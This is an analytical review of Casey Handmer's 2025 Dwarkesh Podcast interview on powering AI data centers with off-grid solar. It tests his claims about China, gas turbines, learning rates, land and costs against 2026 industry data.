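# Casey Handmer on the Dwarkesh Podcast: solar power, AI data centers and growth

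## The interview and its opening question about China

Casey Handmer is a physicist who runs Terraform Industries, a company that uses solar electricity to make synthetic methane fuel from water and carbon dioxide taken from the air. On 15 August 2025 he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel's interview show, to discuss where the electricity for artificial intelligence will come from. In the 68-minute episode, *China is killing the US on energy*, Handmer defends an unpopular forecast that the data centers that run AI will need more power than turbine makers and the public grid can supply. He expects their owners to build solar farms with batteries instead, many of them off-grid, meaning not connected to the public electricity network. Patel repeatedly pointed out that the hyperscalers, companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Google that build very large data centers, were choosing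 natural gas at the time.

The two men discussed China for about eight minutes, then turned to gas turbines, the falling price of solar panels, the layout of a 5-gigawatt solar site, environmental permits, and batteries as a substitute for power lines. They spent the last twenty minutes on economic growth and computers in space.

Handmer earned a PhD at Caltech, worked on Hyperloop (a scheme for trains in near-vacuum tubes) and then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and founded Terraform almost four years before the interview. He has a stake in solar power because Terraform's fuel depends on it being cheap, and he closed the episode by recruiting engineers. He also told Patel that pretty much every AI company you could name had phoned him for advice, though he named none of them. Those calls show that the companies were curious about solar, but not that they were ordering it, and Handmer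 said the hyperscalers "probably know more about it than I do".

Handmer first made his case in a March 2024 blog post, "How to Feed the AIs", which he wrote after a dinner conversation with Patel. In the interview he said he was "dead serious" about his forecast and that all the forecasters in the area he considers respectable disagree with him. He may have meant the forecast in another post, about batteries taking over the work of the grid, because he and Patel had just mentioned both posts.

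Power is the rate at which a machine uses or supplies energy, and energy is that rate multiplied by time. A data center that draws one megawatt (MW, a million watts) uses 24 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The H100, an Nvidia AI chip used as the unit of computing in the interview, draws about a kilowatt, so a gigawatt runs roughly a million of them. Nameplate capacity is the power that a panel or plant delivers under ideal conditions, and the capacity factor is average output divided by nameplate capacity. Handmer uses a capacity factor of about 25% for solar in Texas, so 4 MW of panels there yield about 1 MW on average.

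### Why China might win by default

Patel said that if AI turns into a race to build solar panels, batteries, chips, transmission lines and transformers, it is the kind of race China is known for winning. China makes 20 times as many solar panels a year as the US. American export controls keep the best AI chips out of China, but Patel expected SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to catch up over time with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. He asked Handmer how the US could win.

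Handmer began by arguing that American investors allocate capital better than China does, and he offered Chinese high-speed rail as an example of waste. Patel answered that poor allocation did not seem to have hampered BYD, the electric-car maker, or CATL, the battery maker, and that China had invested heavily in solar, which Handmer himself considers the key to industrial growth. Handmer allowed that the Chinese might be "accidentally correct". He attributed this to geography, since China gets almost all its oil from the Middle East on tankers that its navy cannot defend.

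Patel then used Handmer's own company, Terraform, to argue against him. Electricity covers only about a third of final energy use in a modern economy. Cheap synthetic fuel would let a country with plenty of electricity cover the rest too, and China has the most electricity. Handmer immediately conceded that the technology "absolutely asymmetrically helps China", though he said Terraform does not work there and has no plans to. He pointed instead to politics and the capacity of autocracies to damage themselves. Patel replied that parts of China are as populous as the US, as wealthy and in many cases as innovative, but neither man offered evidence before they moved on.

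Patel asked what would happen if China stopped selling panels and batteries to the US, as the US does with chips to China. Handmer thought a full break would hurt China more, because China can barely make advanced chips, while American solar manufacturing, though "embryonic", is maybe five years behind. He said the US was already on track for 100 GW of solar a year, that automated American factories could match Chinese costs, and that the whole chain "from dirt to the finished module" could move to the US in two years or less.

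That last estimate, of two years, assumed that manufacturers would get unlimited money that same day. Patel objected that many of Handmer's predictions describe what a country could do with the motivation of the Second World War, and asked what was likely. Handmer mostly didn't defend the estimate. He argued instead that solar panels would never delay AI, because chips are scarcer, dozens of companies around the world make panels, and Chinese panels would be a bargain even with a 200% tariff.

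### The tariff sum

Handmer is right about cost. He puts the price of finished solar panels at 8 cents a watt before tariffs, and his design needs ten watts of panel for every watt of computing load. A 200% tariff would add 16 cents to each watt of panel, or $1.60 for each watt of load. Patel guessed that the chips for a 5 GW site would cost $250 billion, or $50 a watt, and Handmer agreed. The tariff would therefore equal about 3% of the cost of the chips.

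The US administration has since gone further than Handmer's hypothetical. In August 2026 it ordered a 15% tariff and minimum import prices, effective from 4 December. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), from the US solar industry's trade association, gives the indicative minimum for modules as 38 cents a watt. That is equivalent to a 375% tariff on Handmer's price of 8 cents. The ten watts of panel needed for each watt of load now cost $3.80 instead of 80 cents, or $4.37 if the 15% is added to the minimum price. The increase of $3.00 to $3.57 is 6 or 7% of the price of the chips. A company prepared to spend $50 a watt on chips would probably still pay it.

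But Patel had asked about an embargo, which would limit how many panels the United States could get. At a ratio of ten to one, a single 5 GW site needs 50 GW of panels. The United States installed 43 GW in all of 2025, according to pv magazine's *US solar installations reach 43 GW in 2025 despite slowdown* (2026). Handmer replied that dozens of other manufacturers exist, but that answers Patel's question only if they could supply that much without Chinese silicon and parts. US policy also threatens supply. SEIA also records a White House order of 26 August 2026 that restricts imports of power generation equipment from certain foreign entities, including Chinese ones, with guidance to follow within 120 days.

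### American solar factories in 2026

Most panels start as polysilicon, a highly purified silicon. Manufacturers grow it into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, turn the wafers into cells that produce current, and wire the cells together under glass as modules. Two sets of figures for American capacity at each stage agree closely. Solarbe Global reports SEIA's count as of March 2026, and pv magazine's *U.S. solar faces massive gap between stated capacity and real factory output* gives figures from the research firm InfoLink.

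| Stage | SEIA count, from Solarbe Global (GW a year) | InfoLink count, from pv magazine (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 25 | 21 |
| Wafers | 5 | 5.3 |
| Cells | 3.2 | 3 |
| Modules | 66.6 | 73 |

For modules, Handmer's remark that the US could "copy paste" solar factories holds up well. Before the federal manufacturing tax credits the country had 7 GW of module capacity, by SEIA's count, and in 2025 alone it went from 42.5 to 65.5 GW. The trouble lies upstream. A silicon panel made in America from start to finish has to pass through the narrowest stage, and 3 GW of cells a year is enough, at ten to one, for about 300 MW of data center. (Thin-film panels, which manufacturers make by depositing material directly onto glass, skip these stages and come on top.)

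Two years is a fair estimate for building one factory, but it looks much too short for closing the gap across the whole supply chain. pv magazine puts the time from ordering equipment to commercial output of cells at 18 to 24 months, and companies aim to have 20.5 GW of cell capacity by 2027. SEIA (2026) notes that every stage of the chain now exists somewhere in the US, with Corning's new Michigan plant making wafers, but production remains below domestic demand. Norman (2026) reports in *Section 232 may offer ‘limited prospects' for US solar wafer capacity* that tariffs may do little to expand that capacity. PV Tech's *Part 5*, the last in a series on American solar manufacturing, lists wafers and polysilicon as the stages most likely to need imports even in 2030, five years after Handmer said the US was maybe five years behind.

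His claim that the US is on track for 100 GW a year is weaker. Patel had asked about production, and no complete American supply chain comes near that figure. Handmer may have meant installation, but the US installed 43 GW in 2025, 14% less than the year before. pv magazine attributes the fall to large projects in the last quarter and partly to a new federal law that led developers to delay projects. A baseline forecast reported by Solarbe Global has the US adding 490 GW by 2036, or around 45 GW a year. Demand from AI could push installations above that forecast, but the US was not on track for 100 GW a year in 2025 and still is not.

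### Chips

So the American position rests on Handmer's other claim, that chips will be the scarce resource for everyone. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports that claim.

The best single comparison is between Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, and Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated Horinger's capacity for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building, estimated from those how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. They estimated that Horinger has about 113,000 Huawei Ascend chips in operation, with the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.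 The estimate is loose, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Cottier and Bye blame the gap on American export controls rather than a shortage of electricity, and describe China's energy as abundant. The controls have left Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's in both performance and efficiency. Epoch AI's directory entry, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), lists the site's power as 170 MW, which works out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the figure Handmer uses for a real H100. China can use its surplus power to make up for poor chips, up to a point, but it still has to manufacture them.

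Horinger is only one campus, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) that computing capacity in Inner Mongolia, where Horinger is located, nearly quadrupled in under two years. The AI company DeepSeek plans a cluster there with at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Still, the general picture is as Handmer described it. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as the leader in energy and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors.

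In March 2026, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel (no relation), who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, why chips are so hard to scale. Dylan Patel said that power had been a major bottleneck the year before, but that the bottleneck was now moving back to chips. A data center takes less than a year to build, while a chip factory takes two or three. The factories depend on ASML, the Dutch company whose extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest circuit patterns. By his figures, the chips for one gigawatt need about two million wafer passes through such a machine. One machine handles some 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives roughly 590,000 passes a year, so each gigawatt a year needs about three and a half machines. ASML makes around 70 machines a year and may reach a little over 100 by 2030. The world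 would then have about 700, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

He was far less worried about electricity. Companies can generate it with ship engines, fuel cells, converted aircraft engines, wind, or solar with batteries, and they can afford to do it inefficiently because power is a small part of the cost. This supports Handmer's answer on China but somewhat weakens the rest of his case. If chips run out first and several other sources can supply the power, hyperscalers have less reason to turn to solar. Handmer's case depends on the supply of chips growing fast enough that the other sources of power run short.

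The chip advantage may also be temporary. In a second interview later in 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel said that 70% of new AI capacity, measured in watts, was going into the US and less than 10% into China, down from 30 to 35% in 2022. He attributed the change partly to export controls and partly to American investors' appetite for risk. But he expects Chinese chip factories to expand sharply in 2028, and thought it "completely reasonable" that China could add 50 GW in 2029, though its chips would be weaker and that capacity would be worth perhaps 20 GW of American chips. If Patel is right, the chip shortage on which Handmer's answer depends will start to ease about three years after Handmer gave it, and China will still have its solar panels.

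## Why Handmer expects AI to outgrow gas turbines

Eight minutes into the interview, Patel asked why Handmer was right about solar and the hyperscalers were wrong. He said they were planning data centers of 1 to 5 GW that would open in 2028 or 2030. They could see solar getting cheaper just as Handmer could, yet "the people with actual money on the line are choosing natural gas".

Handmer considers gas a sensible choice for a company that wants power immediately, until too many companies choose it. His example was Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. xAI had no time to put up a building, so it bought one, tapped a local gas line and brought in generators on trucks. A gas pipeline carries far more energy than an overhead power line and is easy to upgrade. Handmer said there were enough turbines to rent for one project like that, and maybe for two.

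After that, more constraints apply. Handmer listed gas, which will get more expensive as the US exports more of it, along with turbines, transformers and grid capacity, since data centers compete with households for electricity. He said gas turbines could power an extra gigawatt of AI every year more or less indefinitely, but questioned whether they could power an extra 5, 50 or 100 gigawatts a year.

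Demand is heading for the upper end of that range. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, forecasts that US data center additions will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. It estimates that the grid gains barely 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can rely on at peak times, and that the grid's spare capacity will run out by 2027. It expects well over half of new US data centers from 2028 to run on power made on site. Handmer seems right to have told Patel that very large loads would have to build their own power plants, as aluminum smelters once did.

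Handmer also cited Henry Kaiser, whose California shipyards grew so fast in the Second World War that they ran short of steel. Kaiser's company built a steel mill and opened a mine to supply it. Handmer thinks xAI in particular could start producing its own supplies in the same way. But an AI company following Kaiser's example might equally pay for a turbine factory, so the comparison doesn't favor solar.

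### Availability against cost

Handmer's central claim about the hyperscalers is that they care about whether they can get power and hardly at all about what it costs. In his example, a chatbot user pays $100 a month and gets perhaps $1,000 of value. Serving that user costs the company about $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), of which about 10 cents is electricity. If electricity became a hundred times more expensive, the 10 cents would become $10. The company could charge $110 and buy turbines at prices that "would make your eyes water".

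Handmer's calculation works only for a customer who uses about a million tokens a month, an assumption he didn't state. That customer pays a hundred times what the service costs to run, so a large rise in the price of electricity looks easy to absorb. A programmer whose AI agents use 50 million tokens a month costs the company $50 to serve, including $5 for electricity. If electricity became a hundred times as expensive, serving that programmer would cost another $495.

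A more modest version of the argument still holds. If electricity is 10% of the cost of serving users, doubling its price raises that cost by 10%, which a company short of computing power would gladly pay. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt from selling access to its models, so waiting a year for cheaper electricity would be a very bad bargain.

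Turbine prices have since provided a rough test of the claim. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report, states that the American manufacturer GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt of gas equipment is expected to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Customers had still signed agreements for 52 GW of its turbines since January. Handmer recalled that the spinning parts of a gas plant cost $35 per megawatt-hour over their life, though he said he didn't know the retail price. At that rate, they cost about $307 million a year for a gigawatt of constant output. A 50% increase would add about $150 million a year, while the chips cost $50 billion.

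However, indifference to cost helps every source of power. It means that the expense of a solar farm with batteries is no longer an objection, but also that cheap panels are not much of an advantage, so solar has to beat other sources on availability.

### The queue for turbines

When Patel asked when the turbines would run out, Handmer said that everything before about 2030 was already "spoken for". GE Vernova's order data support this. GE Vernova (2025) reported that its gas equipment orders and reserved production slots grew from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025, the quarter of the interview. A year later they totaled 122 GW, and GE Vernova (2026) expects at least 130 GW by the end of December. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031, so a new customer in July 2026 faced about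 the same five-year wait as one in August 2025.

Spread over the slightly more than four years to the end of 2030, 122 GW is less than 30 GW a year. ServerNews counts data center operators as about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centers to need more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment a year by 2029. GE Vernova could not supply that much even if it sold only to data centers.

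When explaining why turbines cost so much, Handmer mistakenly told Patel that gas, coal and nuclear plants all turn heat into electricity by the Brayton cycle, as a jet engine does. In that cycle, a machine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and lets the hot gas expand through spinning blades. Coal plants and today's nuclear plants use the Rankine cycle, in which boiling water makes steam that drives a turbine. A combined-cycle gas plant uses both, with the exhaust from the gas turbine boiling the water. The mistake doesn't affect his point about gas, since gas turbines do need fast-spinning parts made of Inconel, a costly nickel alloy that stays strong when very hot.

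### Solar's learning rate

Patel doubted that a shortage of turbines led to solar. Panels have to be manufactured too, so he asked why their supply chain should expand more easily. Handmer answered with the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. He put it at 43% for solar. At that rate, three doublings would cut the price from his figure of 8 cents a watt to about 1.5 cents.

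He added that production doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, which he said means a fall of roughly 15 to 20% a year. His figures imply a faster fall. With a doubling every 2 years, the annual fall is 1 − 0.57^(1/2), or just over 24%, and with one every 2.5 years it is 1 − 0.57^(1/2.5), or 20%. He probably rounded the 43% fall per doubling to 40% and divided by the number of years, which ignores compounding.

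Handmer said the process continues only if demand elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%, exceeds the learning rate. The actual condition is stricter, because a 43% price cut doubles demand on its own only if the elasticity is at least ln 2 / ln(1/0.57), or about 1.23. If the elasticity is lower, the rest of the growth in demand has to come from something else, such as government support or a new use like AI.

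The 43% rate is at the high end of estimates. Analysts who use data going back to the 1970s usually find a long-run rate of 20 to 25%, while rates near 40% come from counting only the years since the mid-2000s, when prices fell unusually fast. At 20%, three doublings would only cut the price from 8 cents a watt to about 4 cents, the annual fall would be 9 to 11%, and the required elasticity would be 3.1. When Patel asked what explained the 43%, Handmer credited some 10,000 process engineers working on it full-time. Patel pointed out that this could be true of any industry.

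For AI, whether the learning rate is 20% or 43% is less important than whether enough panels are available, because a learning rate measures only how quickly something gets cheaper. Handmer used it to show that panels are easy to make in ever larger numbers, which is a separate property. His better evidence is that panel production doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, which means it grows 32 to 41% a year. Turbine makers have had no comparable growth recently, and both men agreed that turbine output had only climbed back to about its level in the early 2000s.

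### Why turbine makers might not expand

Patel then turned the argument around. If demand makes solar cheaper, AI's demand for power ought to do the same for turbines.

Handmer imagined a bank deciding whether to lend GE the money for more factories, and concluded that the investment could not succeed. The new capacity would take three to five years to pay anything back. By then the AI boom might have collapsed, China might have invaded Taiwan, or a competitor might have overtaken GE. To repay the loan, GE would have to run the factories at full capacity for 20 years, selling turbines when solar and batteries were already as cheap as they are now.

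Patel recalled a similar case from a year earlier, when SK Hynix and Samsung were reluctant to make more of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need because they feared that AI demand would not last. Handmer asked whether they had eventually expanded production. Patel thought they had, and Handmer agreed that when suppliers say something can't be done, they mean "write me a check".

That concedes a lot, because Handmer had just argued that AI companies would pay almost anything for power, and such customers are well placed to provide the money. They could take on the risk that worries the bank by paying in advance or guaranteeing to buy the output. His argument holds only if turbine makers would refuse even on those terms.

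Handmer was right that turbine manufacturers' expansion is slow, but wrong to suggest that they would hardly attempt it. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in September 2026 that the company was accelerating its additions of gas capacity by 50% this year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog* (2026). ServerNews reports that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is modernizing its turbine production for AI customers, and that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has passed Siemens Energy in American turbine orders. None of this has shortened GE Vernova's queue yet.

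### Gas without the big turbines

A larger problem for Handmer's argument is that a company can burn gas without buying a large turbine. In a thread responding to the interview, Space Haxx asked whether manufacturers could scale up production of smaller, cruder turbines instead. It was a good question, though much of the alternative to large turbines has come from other kinds of machines.

Waits for gas turbines have grown from the usual 18 months or so to three or four years, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, and a combined-cycle plant can take four to six years from planning to operation. Data center operators have turned to reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a car engine burns gasoline, and to fuel cells, which get electricity from gas by a chemical reaction. Bloom Energy sells fuel cells, and Wärtsilä and Bergen Engines sell engines. Ontiveros and colleagues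 write that overcoming the turbine shortage "proved far easier than many had feared". They warn that turbine orders may be near a temporary peak. Handmer's banker had a similar fear, but here the competition comes from other gas equipment.

Oracle's Project Jupiter, an AI data center complex in New Mexico, is one example of a switch away from gas turbines. In late 2025, its developers were seeking approval for 700 to 900 MW of gas turbines, according to *They Could Be Heroes* (Bargmann, 2025). By June 2026, Oracle had changed the plan to fuel cells that run on natural gas.

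Engines and fuel cells don't solve the problem of gas supply, which was also on Handmer's list, and their makers could have backlogs too at 50 GW a year. But he went almost directly from "there aren't enough turbines" to solar, and for now buyers have mostly responded to the turbine shortage by using gas in other ways.

Researchers also disagree about whether power limits AI at all. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (March 2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes electricity as the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Anson Ho and colleagues argued the opposite that December, in a thesis that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes as "power is less of a bottleneck than you think". Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) follows Epoch AI, arguing that turbine makers can expand and that companies can go off-grid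 with some combination of gas, solar and batteries if they pay more.

### The forecast for 2027

Patel asked what share of new data centers would run on solar in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Handmer said it depended on the supply of chips, so Patel gave figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress: about 10 million H100-equivalents in the world at the time and 100 million by 2028. Handmer said 100 million would draw 100 GW, at a kilowatt each.

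The conversion is rough, because an H100-equivalent measures computing and newer chips do more of it per watt. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, and three years of that would reduce the 100 GW to about 36. But Epoch AI also estimates that AI data centers already had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, three times what 10 million chips would draw at a kilowatt each. The first error makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, so 100 GW remains a reasonable order of magnitude.

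Handmer said the companies calling him were discussing sites of around 5 GW that would be more than 90% solar. A recent paper with Scale Microgrids had proposed 90% solar and 10% gas, but he thought 100% solar was possible. He therefore forecast that by 2027 the majority of new data centers breaking ground would be mostly solar. Patel observed that anyone breaking ground in 2027 would probably be planning it already, and Handmer replied that this was why companies were calling him.

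Handmer was unsure when the companies would run out of transformers, or how much spare capacity they would find on the existing grid. A closed aluminum smelter, for instance, may leave behind a high-capacity power line, and old power plants that run at 40 or 50% of capacity could run at up to about 80%. A data center could move onto the smelter's site, pay for the extra output and install batteries so that it can stop drawing from the grid when power is short. Such a site needs far less land than a solar farm.

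Because 2027 has not begun, the forecast could still come true, but that looks very unlikely. Patel's remark about planning applies more strongly now. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many leading developers are planning gas-friendly sites of 5 GW or more in Texas, the state Handmer favors for solar, because permits for on-site gas are easier to get there. Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the regional grid, and is building its El Paso and Louisiana sites around dedicated gas plants. Ontiveros and colleagues call renewables important to the AI buildout, "just not its most important" part.

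Google has come closest to what Handmer described. It is building the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle with the developer Intersect, combining a data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar and storage. Ojha (2026) reports in *Google, Intersect launch 1GW-plus clean energy-backed data centre project in Texas* that these will supply most of the site's power from the first day, with on-site gas providing a smaller share for reliability. That is much closer to the Scale Microgrids mix than to Handmer's 100% solar.

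Google will also buy solar power in Arkansas, from the first two phases of a 2.5 GW solar farm (JP Casey, 2026, *Cypress Creek and Google start construction at US' largest solar-plus-storage project*). Those phases will have 1.6 GW of panels and 1.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At Handmer's capacity factor of 25%, the panels would average 400 MW, and the batteries could supply that much power for less than five hours, compared with 24 hours in Handmer's design. A data center that relied on this farm would need the grid or another source every night.

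*Oracle seeks 2GW of renewables for New Mexico data centre complex* (Norman, 2026) reports that Oracle is seeking 2 GW of solar, wind, geothermal and other renewables for Project Jupiter to reach "100% carbon-free energy matching" by 2031. Matching generally means buying as much clean energy as the site consumes, regardless of where or when it is generated. The fuel cells would keep using gas in the meantime.

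People who read about the interview secondhand saw little of this skepticism. Kris Abdelmessih's digest, Moontower Meta's *Memorable sections from Casey Handmer on Dwarkesh*, repeats the 2027 forecast, the 43% learning rate and the mistake about the Brayton cycle without challenging them. It also lists the sold-out turbines as a reason hyperscalers choose gas, whereas Handmer had said the shortage would force them to stop choosing it.

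Patel said that natural gas supplied 43% of the power for US data centers at the time, and asked whether Handmer expected solar to approach 100% by 2040. Handmer said yes, though he expected owners to keep existing gas plants running for as long as they made money. Much of the gas equipment that companies are ordering now could therefore still be running in 2040, when a plant that opened in 2030 would be only ten years old.

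## How an off-grid solar data center is sized and what it costs

When Patel asked for the numbers behind a 5 GW solar site, Handmer started with one rack of chips drawing 1 MW. At a capacity factor of 25%, 4 MW of panels would run the rack if every day were equally long and sunny. To allow for winters and storms, Handmer overbuilds by a factor of about 2.5, which brings the panels to 10 MW. He adds 24 MWh of batteries, enough to run the rack for 24 hours. That takes six Tesla Megapacks, each of which holds about 4 MWh and fills one truck. He allows an acre per megawatt of panels, so a 1 MW data center takes up 10 acres.

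A 5 GW site is 5,000 of these: 50 GW of panels, 120 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries and 50,000 acres. Handmer thought a site that large could need 10 to 20% less of each. Even then, its panels would equal about a year of American installations. The world installs something like 650 GW a year, enough for 13 sites at the full 50 GW if they took every panel. The 100 GW of AI the two men discussed would need 1,000 GW of panels, or about a year and a half of world installations. Handmer had doubted that panel supply would ever limit AI, but by his own ratios it could, at least for a few years, if AI companies all took his advice at once.

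### How much reliability is worth buying

Handmer sized the site for four nines, or 99.99% uptime, which allows 53 minutes of lost operation a year, because chips are too expensive to leave idle. He later said that an operator who sees three cloudy days in the forecast would throttle by 5% immediately to avoid throttling by 50% on the third day, and would lose five hours over the year instead of 24. He called this four nines too, but five hours is 0.06% of a year, so the figure is 99.94%.

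The slip matters little, because a company probably shouldn't pay for four nines. In January 2026, Handmer and Matt Weickert published a model of an off-grid solar data center in which the best availability is between 99 and 99.9%. A rough calculation shows why. Chips cost about $50 a watt, so going from 99% to 99.99% availability lets you use another 50 cents' worth of chips for each watt of load. If solar costs 20 cents a watt installed, as the model assumes, 50 cents buys another 2.5 watts of panel. If it costs $1, 50 cents buys half a watt, which won't help much during a cloudy week.

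Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) independently reached nearly the same answer in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. They simulated solar with batteries, gas turbines and the grid at 4,317 locations across the continental US. Raising availability from 90% to 99% was worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in extra computing, and each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) was worth roughly a tenth as much as the one before. They found no location where the extra computing alone covered the cost of going above 99.9%.

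Off-grid solar data centers also have a short operating record. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, knew of no data center running this way in August 2025, and thought the software to operate one reliably did not yet exist. Since then, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*, the data center company Crusoe has run an off-grid site on solar and batteries with 99.2% availability over seven months, and is expanding it from 4 modules to 24. The site is tiny by hyperscaler standards and the record covers less than a full year of seasons, but the availability is within the range that Handmer and Weickert recommend.

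Location matters more than Handmer suggested. He told Patel that "you can do it anywhere you can find the land" and that Europe's seasons are not a big deal. In the simulations, the cost depended much more on a site's worst five days than on its yearly sunshine. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about the same sunlight over a year. Power cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

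### Land

Handmer has given three figures for the land needed per megawatt of data center, all of which look low: 20 acres in his 2024 blog post, 10 in the interview and 15 in January 2026.

At the 25% efficiency Handmer gave Patel, a square meter of panel yields 250 watts in full sun. An acre is 4,047 square meters, so it holds a megawatt of panels only if they cover all of it, with no gaps between rows or tracks for maintenance. Solar farms in Texas usually reach a capacity factor of 25% or more by using panels that turn to follow the sun, which need wide gaps so that the rows don't shade each other. Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. With that spacing, Handmer's 50 GW would take up about 208,000 acres, or 326 square miles, about four times his estimate. Reinhardt reproduces a layout from the Scale Microgrids study, which proposed 90% solar and 10% gas. Even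 with gas to help in winter, the layout has 19.7 square miles of panels for a 500 MW data center, or 25 acres per megawatt of data center.

For scale, Handmer mentioned the Manhattan Project sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which he put at about 100,000 acres each, though Hanford is closer to 370,000. A government has set aside this much land before, but it did so during a war, and Patel complained that Handmer's predictions tend to assume wartime motivation.

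Land adds little to the cost. Handmer guessed that 50,000 acres would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or 0.1% of the project, and four times as much would still be under 1%. Newkirk and colleagues also found the cost of land negligible. Assembling the land is harder. Someone in the industry had told Patel that the panels were easy to get, but that finding so much contiguous land and getting permission to connect it was a big hassle. Handmer agreed that it's "kind of a nightmare", but said the land needn't be in one piece, because a developer can wire separate fields together.

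A commenter on the podcast's website made a better version of this objection. The first 45 square miles, which the commenter took as the area for 1 GW, will be flat, sunny and politically easy to build on. The next 45 will be a bit worse on every count, with more litigation and longer power lines, until each further acre takes a lot of money and time. The commenter thought this might eventually make orbit competitive. The differences between sites in the simulations support the idea that good land runs out, but that may take a while. The Scale Microgrids study found room for more than 1,200 GW of data centers in the US Southwest, twelve times the 100 GW that Handmer and Patel discussed. That figure includes all suitable land, whether or not its owners would sell.

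### The price of a 5 GW site

Patel said that solar costs about a dollar a watt including installation. Handmer replied that panels cost 8 cents a watt and that everything else should cost less than they do, because the panels are the "magic part". That would put a finished solar farm below 16 cents a watt. By January 2026, he and Weickert assumed 20 cents a watt ($200 per kilowatt) for solar and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries. For gas, they assumed $2,500 per kilowatt for turbines and $55 per megawatt-hour of electricity for fuel.

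At those prices, 50 GW of panels cost $10 billion and 120 GWh of batteries cost $24 billion. A 5 GW gas plant costs $12.5 billion to build, and the fuel to generate 438 million MWh over ten years costs another $24 billion. Without interest, solar is cheaper, at $34 billion compared with about $37 billion for gas.

The result depends almost entirely on Handmer's solar price of 20 cents per watt. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) prices both options for a 627 MW data center in West Texas that opens in 2028. It puts batteries at $210 per kilowatt-hour, about the same as Handmer's price, but the solar farm at $1,118 per kilowatt, more than five times his. The table applies each set of prices to Handmer's 5 GW design.

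| Prices used | Panels, 50 GW | Batteries, 120 GWh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmer and Weickert | $10 billion | $24 billion | $34 billion |
| Patel's $1 a watt, batteries as above | $50 billion | $24 billion | $74 billion |
| S&P Global | $56 billion | $25 billion | $81 billion |

Handmer and Weickert calculate that solar is cheaper than gas when 1.3 times the battery price per kilowatt-hour, plus the solar price per kilowatt, is below $500. Their own prices give $460, so solar is slightly cheaper. S&P Global's prices give about $1,390, so gas is cheaper. The gas plant and its fuel cost about $7,300 per kilowatt over ten years. Dividing that by the $500 threshold implies that the model uses roughly 15 kW of panels and 19 kWh of batteries for each kilowatt of load. That is more panels and fewer batteries than in the interview, which would explain why the land figure rose from 10 acres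 to 15.

With batteries at $200, solar has to cost less than 24 cents a watt installed. The new US minimum import price is 38 cents a watt for the module alone, before installation, so solar built with imported panels currently costs too much to meet the rule in the US.

Two other assumptions favor solar. The first is leaving out interest, which helps solar because all of its spending comes at the start. At 7% interest, the base rate in the Newkirk simulations, ten years of fuel costs $17 billion in today's money instead of $24 billion, and gas is nearly $5 billion cheaper than solar. The second is a high fuel price. S&P Global puts the full cost of power from its gas plant at $61 per megawatt-hour, and its figures imply that construction accounts for about half of that, which leaves roughly $31 for fuel and upkeep. At $31 instead of $55, Handmer's gas plant would cost $26 billion over ten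 years. The ten-year horizon, however, favors gas, since panels last about 25 years and need no fuel.

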